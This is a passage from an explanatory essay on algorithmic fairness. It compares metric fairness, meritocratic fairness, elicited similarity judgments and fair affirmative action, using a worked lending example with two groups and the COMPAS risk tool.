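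To assess whether actions are fair, Hellman looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, as Babic and Johnson King do. COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants, and about 0.76 among white defendants. Infra-marginality can produce such a difference by itself, as it does for the lender, and Hellman treats unequal ratios only as a reason to suspect unfairness.

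The distinction between beliefs and actions explains how a judge could accept calibrated scores and still object to what a court does with them. It does not determine what the court should do, because decisions normally depend on beliefs. The argument for a single cutoff still applies to actions, as does Long's argument for adjusting the cutoff to the harm that mistakes cause.

Hellman recommends making predictions more accurate, which both camps can support. For calibrated scores, if repayers have the same average score y in both groups, the gap between defaulters' average scores is (1 − y) times the difference between the groups' odds of repayment. In the lending example that difference is 0.80, so raising y from 0.7 to 0.9 would cut the gap from 0.24 to 0.08. Better predictions may require using race, for example to learn which features predict well for which group. Hellman argues that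 American anti-discrimination law restricts this less than many designers assume.

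## Treating similar people similarly

The conflicting criteria all compare averages across groups, so a lender could satisfy any one of them and still give two nearly identical applicants very different chances of getting a loan. Dwork and colleagues instead propose that a classifier should treat two people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task. This is a version of an old maxim in ethics and law, often credited to Aristotle, that we should treat like cases alike.

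*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) illustrates the appeal of individual fairness with two college applicants from the same high school who have similar grades and test scores, but one comes from a less wealthy family. An algorithm trained on past admissions gives the wealthier applicant a 90% chance of admission and the other a 70% chance. If wealth shouldn't matter for admission, nothing justifies the gap, and we can see this without knowing how the algorithm treats rich and poor applicants on average.

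### The condition

The formal version, metric fairness, uses two distances. The similarity metric d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, usually from 0 to 1. The classifier M gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over outcomes, and D measures how different two distributions are. For every pair of people, metric fairness requires

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

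Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Two people at distance 0 must have identical chances, while the condition sets no limit on how differently the classifier can treat two people at distance 1.

The usual choice for D is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two people's outcome probabilities. Bias in statistical parity is measured the same way, but between two groups. Suppose a lender offers one applicant good terms with probability 0.5, offers poor terms with probability 0.3, and refuses with probability 0.2. For a second applicant, these probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The differences are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, so the distance is half their sum, 0.3. If the lender can only approve or refuse, the distance is the difference between the two applicants' approval probabilities.

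Useful rules of this kind almost always need randomness. If a rule gives everyone a definite yes or no, any two people it treats differently have approval probabilities of 1 and 0, which the condition allows only at distance 1. An ordinary cutoff therefore fails whenever some people fall just above it and others just below. In *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, Zuo and Khalili (2026) prove a stronger result for applicants who can pay to improve their features: under a fixed cutoff, for any fixed multiple, some pair's approval probabilities differ by more than that multiple of their distance. Drawing the cutoff at random solves the problem if the draw is spread out enough. Fleisher mentions a related complaint by Johnson and Jordan, that a strict principle of treating like cases alike would forbid sharp limits such as a minimum driving age.

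### The lender's best rule

A lottery that gives everyone the same chance always satisfies metric fairness, so the lender always has at least one permitted rule and can look for the one it likes best. Dwork and colleagues let the lender assign a loss to each outcome for each person. They then choose everyone's probabilities to minimize the average expected loss, subject to the fairness condition for every pair of people. This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The lender can't choose the metric, but it can choose any losses. For example, two advertisers could use the same metric while one looks for people with good credit and the other for people with bad credit.

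In the lending example, let the distance between two applicants be the difference between their scores. A repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 2. Applicants with the same score are at distance 0, so they must have the same chance, and the program has only two unknowns: h for high scorers and l for low scorers. A loan to a high scorer earns 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 on average, and a loan to a low scorer loses 1.4. With 800 high scorers and 1,200 low scorers, the lender's problem is to

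maximize 320h − 1,680l

subject to |h − l| ≤ 0.6, with h and l between 0 and 1

The lender can raise h to 0.6 while leaving l at 0. After that, each extra percentage point for high scorers gains 3.2 but requires an extra point for low scorers, which loses 16.8. The best rule therefore approves high scorers with probability 0.6 and never approves low scorers. It earns 192, compared with 320 under the usual cutoff.

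On average the lender now refuses 320 high scorers, of whom 256 would have repaid, and no low scorer gains anything. Approval rates fall to 36% in Blue and 12% in Green. Metric fairness guarantees statistical parity only when the two groups are close together under the metric, which they aren't here. The remaining gap of 24 points equals the gap in base rates. In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva argues that the Lipschitz condition is closely related to base rate tracking, even though its purpose is to protect individuals.

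These results depend on the scale of the metric. If high and low scorers were at distance 1, the usual cutoff would satisfy the condition, but at distance 0 only a lottery would. The results also depend on the choice of D. Dwork and colleagues also consider a measure based on the ratio between two people's chances. Under that measure, at a distance of 0.6, a high scorer's chance could be at most about 1.8 times a low scorer's. The lender would then lose money at any approval rate above zero, so its best rule would be to lend to no one.

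### Discrimination the condition rules out

An appendix by Dwork and colleagues lists six discriminatory practices, most of which can occur without anyone mentioning race or sex. In the lending example, with the score difference as the metric, the condition rules out all six, because each practice gives some pair of applicants chances of a loan that differ too much given their scores.

| Practice | What the lender does | Pair that violates the condition |
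|---|---|---|
| Explicit discrimination | Approves Blue high scorers and refuses Green ones | A Blue and a Green high scorer |
| Redundant encoding | Does the same, but identifies Green applicants from their browsing history | A Blue and a Green high scorer |
| Redlining | Refuses everyone in mostly Green Riverside | High scorers in Hillside and Riverside |
| Cutting off a segment | Refuses everyone in a district that is slightly more Green than average | High scorers inside and outside the district |
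| Self-fulfilling prophecy | Approves Green low scorers and refuses Green high scorers | A low and a high scorer in Green |
| Reverse tokenism | Refuses one excellent Blue applicant to show Green applicants that Blue people get refused too | That applicant and an approved high scorer |

Metric fairness protects against redlining, which calibration could not detect. The protection also carries over to later decisions that use only the classifier's output. In an example by Dwork and colleagues, an advertising network sorts website visitors into 66 groups, and a bank uses the groups to decide which credit card to show each visitor. If the sorting satisfies metric fairness, so does any choice of card that depends only on the group.

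But the table assumes that the metric ignores neighbourhoods. If the metric counted living in Riverside as a large difference, redlining would satisfy the condition. The condition also doesn't require the lender to favour high scorers. In both groups, the lender could approve low scorers with probability 0.6 and never approve high scorers, and the gap would still be within the limit.

### Treating everyone equally badly

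Fleisher argues that similar treatment is not enough for fairness. If a college rejects every applicant, metric fairness holds because everyone is treated the same, but applicants who could have succeeded there can rightly complain. Or suppose a court's risk tool satisfies metric fairness, and its makers then raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason. The differences between people's scores stay the same, so the tool still satisfies metric fairness, but everyone has a complaint. Any arbitrary change that makes everyone equally worse off produces another such case.

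One reply is that these people suffer an injustice but not unfairness, because unfairness requires a comparison with someone else. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) recount that the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser reportedly said after a campus protest that the police had treated him unjustly but not unfairly, since they hit him without provocation but did the same to everyone else. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness notions should rest on comparisons, and that any violation of an individual notion should leave finite evidence. Two similar people who are treated differently are enough to show a violation of metric fairness, but rejecting everyone produces no such pair.

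Fleisher has several answers. On an influential view, justice simply is fairness. Fairness may also require that people's treatment be justifiable to them, and arbitrary rejection isn't. If a rejected applicant called the decision unfair, we wouldn't correct their choice of word. And a notion of fairness that permits clearly wrong decisions is less useful for making algorithms ethical, whatever we call it. This last answer is the strongest because it doesn't depend on how we use the word "fair". But it also applies to group criteria, since a college that rejects everyone satisfies statistical parity and equalized odds. The case is plausible, because refusing everyone was the lender's best rule under the ratio measure.

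### Equal chances, unequal results

Under the lender's best rule, about 360 of the 600 Blue high scorers get a loan and the rest don't, although nothing relevant distinguishes them. Metric fairness gives them all the same chance of a loan, but a random draw still decides who gets one.

*Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (Cerbone, 2021) discusses two puzzles from Cynthia Dwork about treating similar people similarly. In the first, an interviewer picks a letter at random and rejects everyone whose name starts with it, which seems fair but arbitrary. If the interviewer instead rejects names starting with A because he has always disliked the letter, did the random draw just happen twenty years earlier, when the applicants' parents named them? In the second, a court has ten felons to sentence and five prison beds. Choosing five at random seems unacceptable, yet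 people accept hearing the cases in random order, with the judge sending the first five to prison and releasing the rest because the prison is full.

A lottery is easiest to defend when there isn't enough for everyone, as on Long's caving trip. Our lender has enough money for all 800 high scorers. It refuses some of them only to limit their advantage over low scorers, who gain nothing from the refusals. The case for a lottery is better when scores take many values. At these costs the usual cutoff is a score of two-thirds, so someone with 0.68 always gets a loan and someone with 0.66 never does. Metric fairness would limit the difference in their chances to two percentage points.

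The lender could also avoid giving different answers to people with the same score by drawing one random cutoff for everybody. If it picks the cutoff uniformly at random between 0.2 and 1.2, high scorers still have a 60% chance of a loan and low scorers have none, but all high scorers get the same answer. The drawback is a 40% chance that the lender makes no loans.

### Who decides who is similar?

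The most common objection is that choosing the metric already means deciding which people should be treated similarly. Chouldechova and Roth say that defining the metric would itself seem to require solving a non-trivial fairness problem.

Fleisher gives the example of two universities that both use race in admissions. The first wants students who will succeed. Because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back, the university's algorithm learns to prefer white applicants, which makes its predictions more accurate. The second adds points to Black applicants' test scores to correct for possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. It might count a white applicant who scored 1400 and a Black applicant who scored 1250 as similar. Each university can construct a metric under which it treats similar people similarly. To distinguish the two policies, we need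 a moral judgment about how race may count, and the idea of similarity doesn't supply one. Philosophers call this the problem of emptiness, and lawyers know it from disputes about precedent, where the parties usually disagree about whether two cases are alike.

Dwork and colleagues accept that justifying the metric is one of the hardest parts of their approach. They want it to be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator would usually impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. They point out that lenders and colleges already use metrics, such as credit scores. They suggest that a system for finding similar heart patients could be a starting point in health care, but Fleisher doubts it would include the necessary moral judgments.

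Fleisher concludes that metric fairness cannot define fairness without circularity, but allows that a metric could usefully collect many separate judgments and reveal decisions that conflict with them. Fleisher also argues that the principle's fit with our considered judgments about particular cases might justify believing it, but would not make it a definition. Metric fairness is still useful in this more modest role, because it makes disagreements specific. A regulator and a lender, for example, can see that they disagree about whether high and low scorers are 0.6 apart.

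Fleisher's argument from incommensurability is more radical because it implies that some tasks have no accurate metric. Someone torn between an academic job and a charity job may stay undecided even if one employer offers $20 more. If the jobs had been exactly equal in value, the extra $20 should have decided the choice, so the values seem to have no common scale.

The same can happen in admissions. Bridget and Claire have identical grades and test scores, but Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions. The committee cannot choose between them. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points, and the committee reasonably remains undecided. Fleisher takes this indecision to mean that the two are equally far from an ideal applicant, Alice. Bridget is then as far from Alice as Claire was before the retake, and as far as Claire is after it. But the retake moved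 Claire closer to Alice, so no set of distances can satisfy all three statements.

A partial ranking that leaves some people tied would avoid the contradiction, but Fleisher notes that it would constrain decisions less because it contains no magnitudes. Group criteria avoid the problem because they need only group membership. A defender of metric fairness can reply that the metric doesn't have to record every judgment exactly. Only distances that are too large permit unfair treatment, so the committee could use the smallest distance it finds defensible, although this would make decisions more like a lottery.

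### Asking a human arbiter

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, builds a similarity metric from human judgments. The method relies on an arbiter, a fair-minded person who knows the task and can recognize similarity without having to explain it. The arbiter can fairly easily judge whether person a is closer to b or to c, but it is hard to judge consistently how far apart a and b are, so the method uses as few questions of the second kind as possible.

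The method first chooses one person, r, as a reference point. If one person is 0.5 from r and another is 0.2 from r, the two must be at least 0.3 apart by the triangle inequality, so using 0.3 as their distance never overestimates it. The method uses the easy questions to rank everyone by distance from r, and a few hard ones to turn that ranking into numerical distances. For N people and a permitted error of α, the number of easy questions grows as N log N, while the number of hard ones grows only as the larger of 1/α and log N.

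For our 2,000 applicants, the ordering alone would take about 20,000 easy questions. It would also miss some differences, because two people who are both 0.5 from r could be identical or as much as 1 apart. Ilvento therefore uses several randomly chosen reference people and takes the largest resulting estimate for each pair. To cover people the arbiter has never seen, the method also has to learn from examples to predict who falls within a given distance of each reference person. Ilvento assumes this is possible.

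The main results assume that a single arbiter, or several who always agree, gives consistent answers that don't change. A relaxed version allows limited errors and lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide. Fleisher objects that people have systematic biases, often without knowing it. Asking more people cancels out random errors but not a prejudice they share. Fleisher recommends checking a learned metric against group criteria, which can reveal biases that appear only in the aggregate.

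Other work learns metrics from data. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) proposes a metric as the first step in training a fair model. For *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019), 20 people estimated how likely each of 200 Broward County defendants was to reoffend. A metric learned from such estimates would inherit any errors people make in predicting risk.

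### Learning from flagged violations

A regulator may be able to spot unfair decisions without being able to state a metric. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) study an algorithm that makes decisions in rounds. After each round, the regulator identifies which pairs of people the algorithm treated unfairly, but not by how much. They assume the regulator's judgments follow a Mahalanobis metric, which is ordinary straight-line distance after stretching and rotating the features.

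Over T rounds, the algorithm's number of fairness violations grows only with the logarithm of T. Going from a thousand rounds to a million would roughly double the bound. Its total shortfall compared with the best fair policy grows with the square root of T, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. But the algorithm still treats some people unfairly while it learns, and the regulator has to keep watching.

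Chouldechova and Roth asked in 2018 whether such methods could work with people whose judgments don't fit any metric. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) assumes no metric and relies only on an auditor who detects violations. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) replaces the single auditor with changing panels whose members may disagree. Its algorithm also receives the true outcome only for people it approves, as a real lender does.

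### Eliciting judgments about pairs

Jung and colleagues ask stakeholders directly about pairs of people. For each pair, a stakeholder can say that the two should be treated the same, that the first should do at least as well as the second, that the second should do at least as well as the first, or that there should be no constraint. Unlike a metric, the middle two answers specify which person should do at least as well as the other. The answers don't have to be consistent with one another, and stakeholders can disagree.

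The algorithm then looks for the most accurate classifier that roughly respects the answers. It ignores gaps in approval chances up to a limit γ, weights any excess by the share of stakeholders who asked for the constraint, and keeps the average over pairs below a second limit, η. Suppose half the stakeholders think a certain low scorer should do at least as well as a certain high scorer, but the low scorer's chance of approval is 0 and the high scorer's is 0.6. With γ = 0.1, the excess is 0.5, and weighting it by half the stakeholders adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the sum being averaged. Because η limits only the average, the classifier can still badly violate some people's constraints if it respects most of the others.

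In a small study with COMPAS data, Jung and colleagues collected judgments from 43 people. The participants' ideas of fairness varied greatly, and so did the accuracy lost by respecting them. A small fraction of the constraints drawn from these judgments caused most of the difficulty. This is encouraging for accuracy, but it does not settle whose idea of fairness a court should use.

In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) separates the question of which defendants are similar from the question of how large a gap between similar defendants' scores is acceptable. To study similarity, ten people judged 500 pairs of Black defendants and ten judged 500 pairs of white defendants, without seeing race. Agreement was 0.55 for the Black pairs and 0.51 for the white pairs, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. To study acceptable gaps, 30 Black and 30 white respondents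 each judged 200 pairs. The median acceptable gap was about 0.04 for Black respondents and 0.06 for white respondents, but the evidence for a real difference was weak.

Training a model with these limits, instead of a looser limit of 0.10, reduced the rate of violations from 22% to 3%, while accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. But Shah also found a much easier way to comply, which was to move every score nine-tenths of the way toward 0.5. This eliminated all observed violations without changing any decision at a cutoff of 0.5, so people just above and just below the cutoff still got opposite decisions. Regulators should therefore apply the condition to people's chances of each decision, as Dwork and colleagues do, and not just to their scores.

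Standards can also change after a model is in use. Shah considers four people with scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and a rule that neighbours may differ by at most 1/3. A new rule lowers the limit to 1/6 for the first two people and for the last two. Moving each score by 1/12 can satisfy the new rule, but it widens the middle gap to 1/2, which violates the old one. Satisfying both rules requires moving some scores by 1/6. With n people, keeping the old rule can multiply the necessary change by up to n/2.

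### People outside the sample

The linear program sets chances only for the people in it, but a lender also needs a rule for next month's applicants. Chouldechova and Roth report that, for a known metric, Rothblum and Yona proved in 2018 that an approximate version of metric fairness carries over from a sample to new people drawn from the same population. This version allows slightly larger gaps and lets a small share of pairs exceed even those.

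Jung and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for elicited constraints. They add that Rothblum and Yona also showed that the learning problem is computationally hard in the worst case. The algorithm from Jung and colleagues avoids this difficulty by assuming access to a program that solves ordinary classification problems, which usually works in practice.

The exceptions weaken the guarantee to individuals. Our 2,000 applicants form about two million pairs, so an allowance of 1% permits about 20,000 violations. The lender could treat ten applicants unfairly compared with every other applicant and stay within that allowance.

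## Never favoring the less qualified

Metric fairness limits how far apart two applicants' chances can be, but it still lets a lender favor low scorers over high scorers. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) proposes meritocratic fairness, which rules this out by treating it as unfair to prefer one person to another who is at least as well qualified. This definition doesn't need a regulator to supply a similarity metric, because a person's merit is whatever the decision-maker is already trying to predict.

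### Merit in sequential choice

Joseph and colleagues developed the definition for a lender that learns as it goes. In each round, one applicant arrives from each of k groups, and the lender chooses one of them and sees how the loan turns out. An applicant's merit, f, is the expected payoff of the loan given the applicant's features and group. If π is an applicant's chance of being chosen, then with high probability, in every round and for every pair of applicants i and j,

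π(i) > π(j) only if f(i) > f(j)

Under this definition, equally qualified applicants must have equal chances. A more qualified applicant may have a higher chance but doesn't have to, so a lottery that gives everyone the same chance always complies.

A lender that knew every applicant's merit would lose nothing by following the fairness condition, since it could choose the best one. The condition slows down a lender that has to learn who is likely to repay. Suppose the lender's data put three applicants' chances of repaying at 60–75%, 70–85% and 80–95%. The lowest and highest ranges don't overlap, but the first applicant might be as good as the second, and the second as good as the third. The algorithm that Joseph and colleagues propose therefore gives all three the same chance of being chosen. Without the fairness condition, an algorithm can start to perform well after a number of rounds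 proportional to k, the number of groups. With it, the number is proportional to k³, and they prove that no fair algorithm can do better. For ten groups, that is roughly a hundred times as many rounds.

In a follow-up, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016), Joseph, Kearns and colleagues drop the groups and compare every applicant with every other. They call the condition "weakly" meritocratic because it never requires a lender to favor the better applicant. They don't tolerate even a small share of unfair decisions, because that could allow discrimination against an equally small population.

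### When a small difference decides everything

Meritocratic fairness forbids favoring a less qualified applicant over a more qualified one, but it does not limit how much a difference in merit can matter. It therefore permits the sharp cutoff that metric fairness rules out, where an applicant with a score of 0.68 always gets a loan and one with 0.66 never does.

Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, object both to this and to choosing at random when one option is much better. They would choose each candidate with a probability equal to the chance that the candidate turns out to be the best. Suppose the lender has one loan to give to either a high scorer or a low scorer, whose outcomes are independent. The chance that only the high scorer would repay is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and that only the low scorer would is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If ties are split equally,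 the high scorer should get the loan 80% of the time and the low scorer 20%. This lowers the chance of repayment from 80% to 68%.

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) argue in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* that close candidates should be treated similarly because we are unsure which is better. If two job applicants have grade averages of 3.9 and 3.8, the gap is only weak evidence about who would do the job better, so always ranking the first one higher would be very unfair. Their principle is that if A is at least as good as B with probability ρ, A should be treated at least as well as B with probability at least ρ. If we knew that A was slightly better, we could always rank A first.

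Ordinary people also seem to want more than meritocratic fairness requires. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked 200 Americans how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants. When the applicants' repayment rates were 55% and 50%, participants rated an equal split as fairer than giving everything to the better applicant. At 90% and 10%, they rated giving everything to the better applicant as fairer. For all four pairs of rates tested, they rated a split in proportion to repayment rates as fairer than an equal one. In a second study, 1,800 people also saw the applicants' race. At 70% and 40%, they rated an equal split as fairer than giving everything to the better applicant only when that applicant was white. Meritocratic fairness permits all three divisions, so the surveys don't count against it as a minimum requirement.

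A lender can also satisfy both individual definitions at once. The lender's best rule under metric fairness, which approves high scorers with probability 0.6 and never approves low scorers, already satisfies both. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) describes meritocratic fairness as including both requirements.

### What counts as merit

Joseph and colleagues define merit as an expected payoff, which in lending depends on the probability of repayment. Chouldechova and Roth describe merit as the true outcome, which the algorithm doesn't know. The two definitions agree if people's features determine exactly who will repay. Otherwise they can lead to opposite conclusions, as in the lending example.

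If merit is the true outcome, there are only two levels of it, and the definition becomes three conditions on a batch classifier:

1. Any two people who would repay have the same chance of approval.
2. Any two people who would default have the same chance of approval.
3. Nobody who would repay has a lower chance than somebody who would default.

The lender's usual policy violates the first condition, because 160 of Green's repayers have high scores and always get a loan, while the other 160 have low scores and never do. The only policy based on the scores that satisfies the condition is to give everyone the same chance. The lender can't tell high scorers apart, so they share one chance of approval, and low scorers likewise share another. Both sets contain repayers, so the condition requires the two chances to be equal. Considering applicants' groups as well doesn't help, because each group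 has repayers at each score.

The same argument applies to any imperfect predictor. If even one set of indistinguishable applicants contains both repayers and defaulters, every other repayer and every other defaulter must have the same chance of approval as that set. Only 880 of the 2,000 applicants would repay, so the lender does best to refuse everyone unless a default costs less than about 0.79 times what a repaid loan earns.

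If merit is the probability of repayment, the usual policy passes. High scorers are better qualified than low scorers and have a better chance of approval, and applicants with the same score have the same chance in both groups. The lender's policy under equalized odds now fails, because it approves all of Green's high scorers but only 65.8% of Blue's. The probability version therefore supports a single cutoff and costs the lender nothing, but it does not protect the 240 low scorers who would have repaid.

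### Groups of one

The outcome version amounts to equalized odds with each person as a separate group, plus the third condition. The error rate for a group of one is an average over the classifier's random choices, not over people. If the rates were equal for everyone with the same outcome, they would also be equal across any groups.

These conditions are hard to apply to individuals because each person supplies only one outcome. An auditor can estimate a group's repayment rate to within about five percentage points from 400 members, but a group of one gives an estimate of either 0% or 100%. A lender could satisfy all three conditions on its past records by approving everyone who repaid and refusing everyone who defaulted, but it couldn't use that rule on next month's applicants, because each would be a new group with no recorded outcome.

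The probability version has a similar problem when each applicant has a unique combination of features, because one repaid loan can't show whether the borrower's chance of repaying was 0.2 or 0.8. To learn about one person from others, the lender has to assume something about how features relate to outcomes.

Joseph and colleagues show that a lender can learn to meet this condition if the chance of repaying depends linearly on applicants' features. Suppose the chance is 0.2, plus 0.4 for a steady job, plus 0.2 for no missed payments. A lender that has seen people with neither advantage and people with each one alone can infer a chance of 0.8 for applicants with both, even if it has never met any. But if the relationship isn't linear and their real chance is 0.5, the lender will still prefer them to applicants with only a steady job, whose chance is 0.6, and will violate the condition without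 knowing it.

Other assumptions help much less. For example, people might repay if and only if they have graduated from college, have a clean driving record and have never defaulted. If the lender knows that the rule has this form but not which features it involves, a fair algorithm may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of features. A linear relationship isn't enough for the outcome version either, unless the features also determine the outcome without error.

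### Averaging over many decisions

Another way around the problem is to collect more than one outcome per person. Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, point out that many similar decisions are often made about the same person. Internet users see many targeted ads, and students in New York apply to several public schools at once. A person's error rate can then be the share of these decisions that are wrong, instead of an average over people.

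Average individual fairness requires this error rate to be within α of a common value γ for all but a share β of people. With γ = 20%, α = 5% and β = 1%, for example, at least 99% of people would receive wrong decisions between 15% and 25% of the time. A variant equalizes false positive or false negative rates across people instead.

The training method is a game between a learner and an auditor. In each round, the auditor puts more weight on people whose error rates are too high and less on those whose rates are too low. The learner then uses those weights to refit the classifier for every task, and the final classifiers average over all the rounds. Each person's weight is the same for every task, so the learner can reuse the weights for new tasks.

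Kearns and colleagues prove that with enough people and tasks in the training data, the result is nearly as accurate as the best fair solution and remains approximately fair for new people and new tasks. They assume nothing about how features relate to outcomes. But the guarantee requires a lot of data. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving α multiplies the number of tasks in the bound by 16 and the number of people by 64.

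They tested the method on American census data, with 200 neighbourhoods as the "individuals", 50 yes-or-no variables as the tasks and 20 other variables as features. It achieved lower error for a given level of fairness than mixing the most accurate model with random guesses. On 200 new neighbourhoods and 25 new tasks, both error and unfairness were higher, but stricter settings still produced fairer results. This evidence is only empirical, because there were far too few data for the theorem to guarantee anything, and it comes from neighbourhoods rather than people facing real decisions.

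Guessing at random on every task satisfies the definition, since each person is then misclassified half the time. The definition also counts every mistake equally, whether it is a wrongly refused mortgage or an irrelevant ad. It doesn't help a lender that makes only one decision per applicant, or that never learns how the same people fared elsewhere.

### Does a person have a true probability?

The probability version of meritocratic fairness assumes that each applicant has a probability of repaying, but this probability depends on what the lender knows. Under the original scores, a low scorer in Hillside has a 0.2 chance of repaying and a high scorer in Riverside has a 0.8 chance, so the Riverside applicant is better qualified. The earlier lender that scored people only by neighbourhood would put their chances at 0.59 and 0.29, which makes the Hillside applicant better qualified. Both sets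 of scores are calibrated. If merit means the probability of repaying given the features the lender uses, redlining satisfies meritocratic fairness.

Using everything there is to know about a person may not solve this problem. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. We can look up the death rate among people of Sam's age, sex and smoking habits, but as we add more characteristics, the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left. Dawid sees no good reason to think the rate would settle at some "deep" risk before then. With complete information, it might be 0 or 1, which would make the probability version the same as the outcome version.

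The problem also arises in medicine. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reports that valid prediction methods can give very different risk estimates for the same patient.

Outcome data can't show whether people's true probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1 or all exactly 0 or 1, as Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) explain in *Outcome Indistinguishability*. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates this with rain. In one world, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In another, God picked half the days at random in advance and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. We couldn't tell the two worlds apart from their weather records. Likewise, our high scorers might each have an 80% chance of repaying, or four in five might be certain to repay and the rest certain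 to default.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) concludes that every probability comes from a prediction method, which includes a choice of what information to use. Such probabilities are useful if they add up to the number of events that occur in the sets of cases that matter for a decision. A lender can plan its profits if it knows that about 640 of 800 borrowers will repay, whoever they are, but an applicant who claims to be better qualified than someone else needs more than accurate totals.

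Still, some sets of predictions are better than others. Roth and colleagues show that if two models disagree substantially about many people, there is a large group for which their average predictions differ, and data on that group will prove at least one model wrong. In our example, one such group is the 150 high scorers in Riverside. The original scores predict that 80% of them will repay, while the neighbourhood scores predict 29%. The lender's records would show that 80% do. Correcting the neighbourhood model for this group makes it more accurate. Repeating the process eventually produces two models that agree about almost everyone, although both may still be far from the truth.

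That leaves the people about whom the models still disagree. Roth and colleagues imagine one of them, Kasey, who won't be comforted to hear that the models agree about 99% of other people. They suggest that such cases are few enough for a decision-maker to send them to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is more favorable to the person.

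## Whether group parity and similar treatment conflict

A lender can satisfy metric fairness and still be far from statistical parity. In the lending example, the best metric-fair rule approved 36% of Blue and 12% of Green. Dwork and colleagues prove how large such a gap can be.

### The earthmover theorem

If each group is a pile of earth, spread over the possible scores in proportion to its members, the earthmover distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. Work is the amount of earth times how far it moves under the similarity metric. In the lending example, 60% of Blue's pile is at the high score, compared with 20% of Green's. Turning Blue's pile into Green's means moving 40% of the earth from the high score to the low one, a distance of 0.6, so the earthmover distance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

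By the theorem, if no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest gap in approval rates that metric fairness allows equals the earthmover distance. The lender's gap of 24 percentage points was therefore the largest possible.

The first half of the proof treats moving the earth as pairing Blue applicants with Green ones. In 60% of the pairs, both applicants have the same score and therefore the same chance of a loan. In the other 40%, a Blue high scorer is paired with a Green low scorer, and their chances differ by at most 0.6. The gap in approval rates is the average difference within pairs, so it cannot exceed 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The second half, that some permitted rule reaches this limit, follows from linear programming, where the least work and the largest gap are solutions to two versions of the same problem.

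More accurate scores would not bring the groups closer. Any calibrated scores average 0.56 in Blue and 0.32 in Green, so the earthmover distance between the groups is at least 0.24, even if the scores predict repayment perfectly. If differences in treatment are instead measured by the ratio between two people's chances, the earthmover distance is only an upper limit on the gap between the groups' average chances, and the largest possible gap in the example is about 12 percentage points.

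### When a lender wants both

A lottery satisfies both definitions, but in the lending example nothing else does. If high scorers have chance h and low scorers chance l in both groups, equal approval rates require

0.6h + 0.4l = 0.2h + 0.8l

which is true only if h = l. Equal opportunity leads to the same result. Unless defaults are cheap, the lender would do better to refuse everyone than to hold a lottery.

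With more than two scores, other solutions exist, but they are perverse. When the scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, as in the earlier example, equal approval rates require the chance of approval at 0.2 to be a weighted average of the chances at 0.9 and 0.6. Unless all three chances are equal, people with the lowest score are more likely to be approved than people with one of the higher scores.

Giving up parity also has risks, as Dwork and colleagues show with a loan advertising example. Suppose a minority makes up 100 of 1,000 people. Ninety of them have low credit scores, as do 90 of the other 900 people, and the metric puts low and high scorers far apart. A company that dislikes the minority could show every low scorer a hostile message instead of a loan offer. This would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of everyone else, without violating metric fairness.

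### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps parity between groups and metric fairness within each group, but relaxes metric fairness between members of different groups. They think this makes particular sense when comparisons across groups are less reliable than comparisons within them. For the lender, the method works as follows:

1. Match each Green applicant with one or more Blue applicants, each with some probability. The matches must cover Blue evenly, be as close as possible under the metric, and be similar for similar Green applicants.
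2. Add the expected profit or loss on each Green applicant to that of their Blue matches.
3. Using these combined figures, find the most profitable metric-fair rule for Blue alone.
4. Give each Green applicant the average chance of their Blue matches.

Suppose a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns. Green high scorers match with Blue high scorers, and each Green low scorer matches half with Blue high scorers and half with Blue low scorers. The resulting chances of a loan are:

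| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 60% | 60% |
| Low scorers | 0% | 30% |

The lender approves 360 people in each group and earns the equivalent of 144 repaid loans, compared with 288 under metric fairness alone and 480 under its usual cutoff. A lottery would lose money. But if a default cost twice as much, the method would also have the lender refuse everyone.

Under parity, Green low scorers have a 30% chance of approval, while Blue low scorers with the same score have none, which violates similar treatment. Dwork and colleagues prove that the worst such violation for each Green member, averaged over Green, is at most the distance the matching covers. Here the average is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, which equals both that limit and the original 24-point gap in approval rates.

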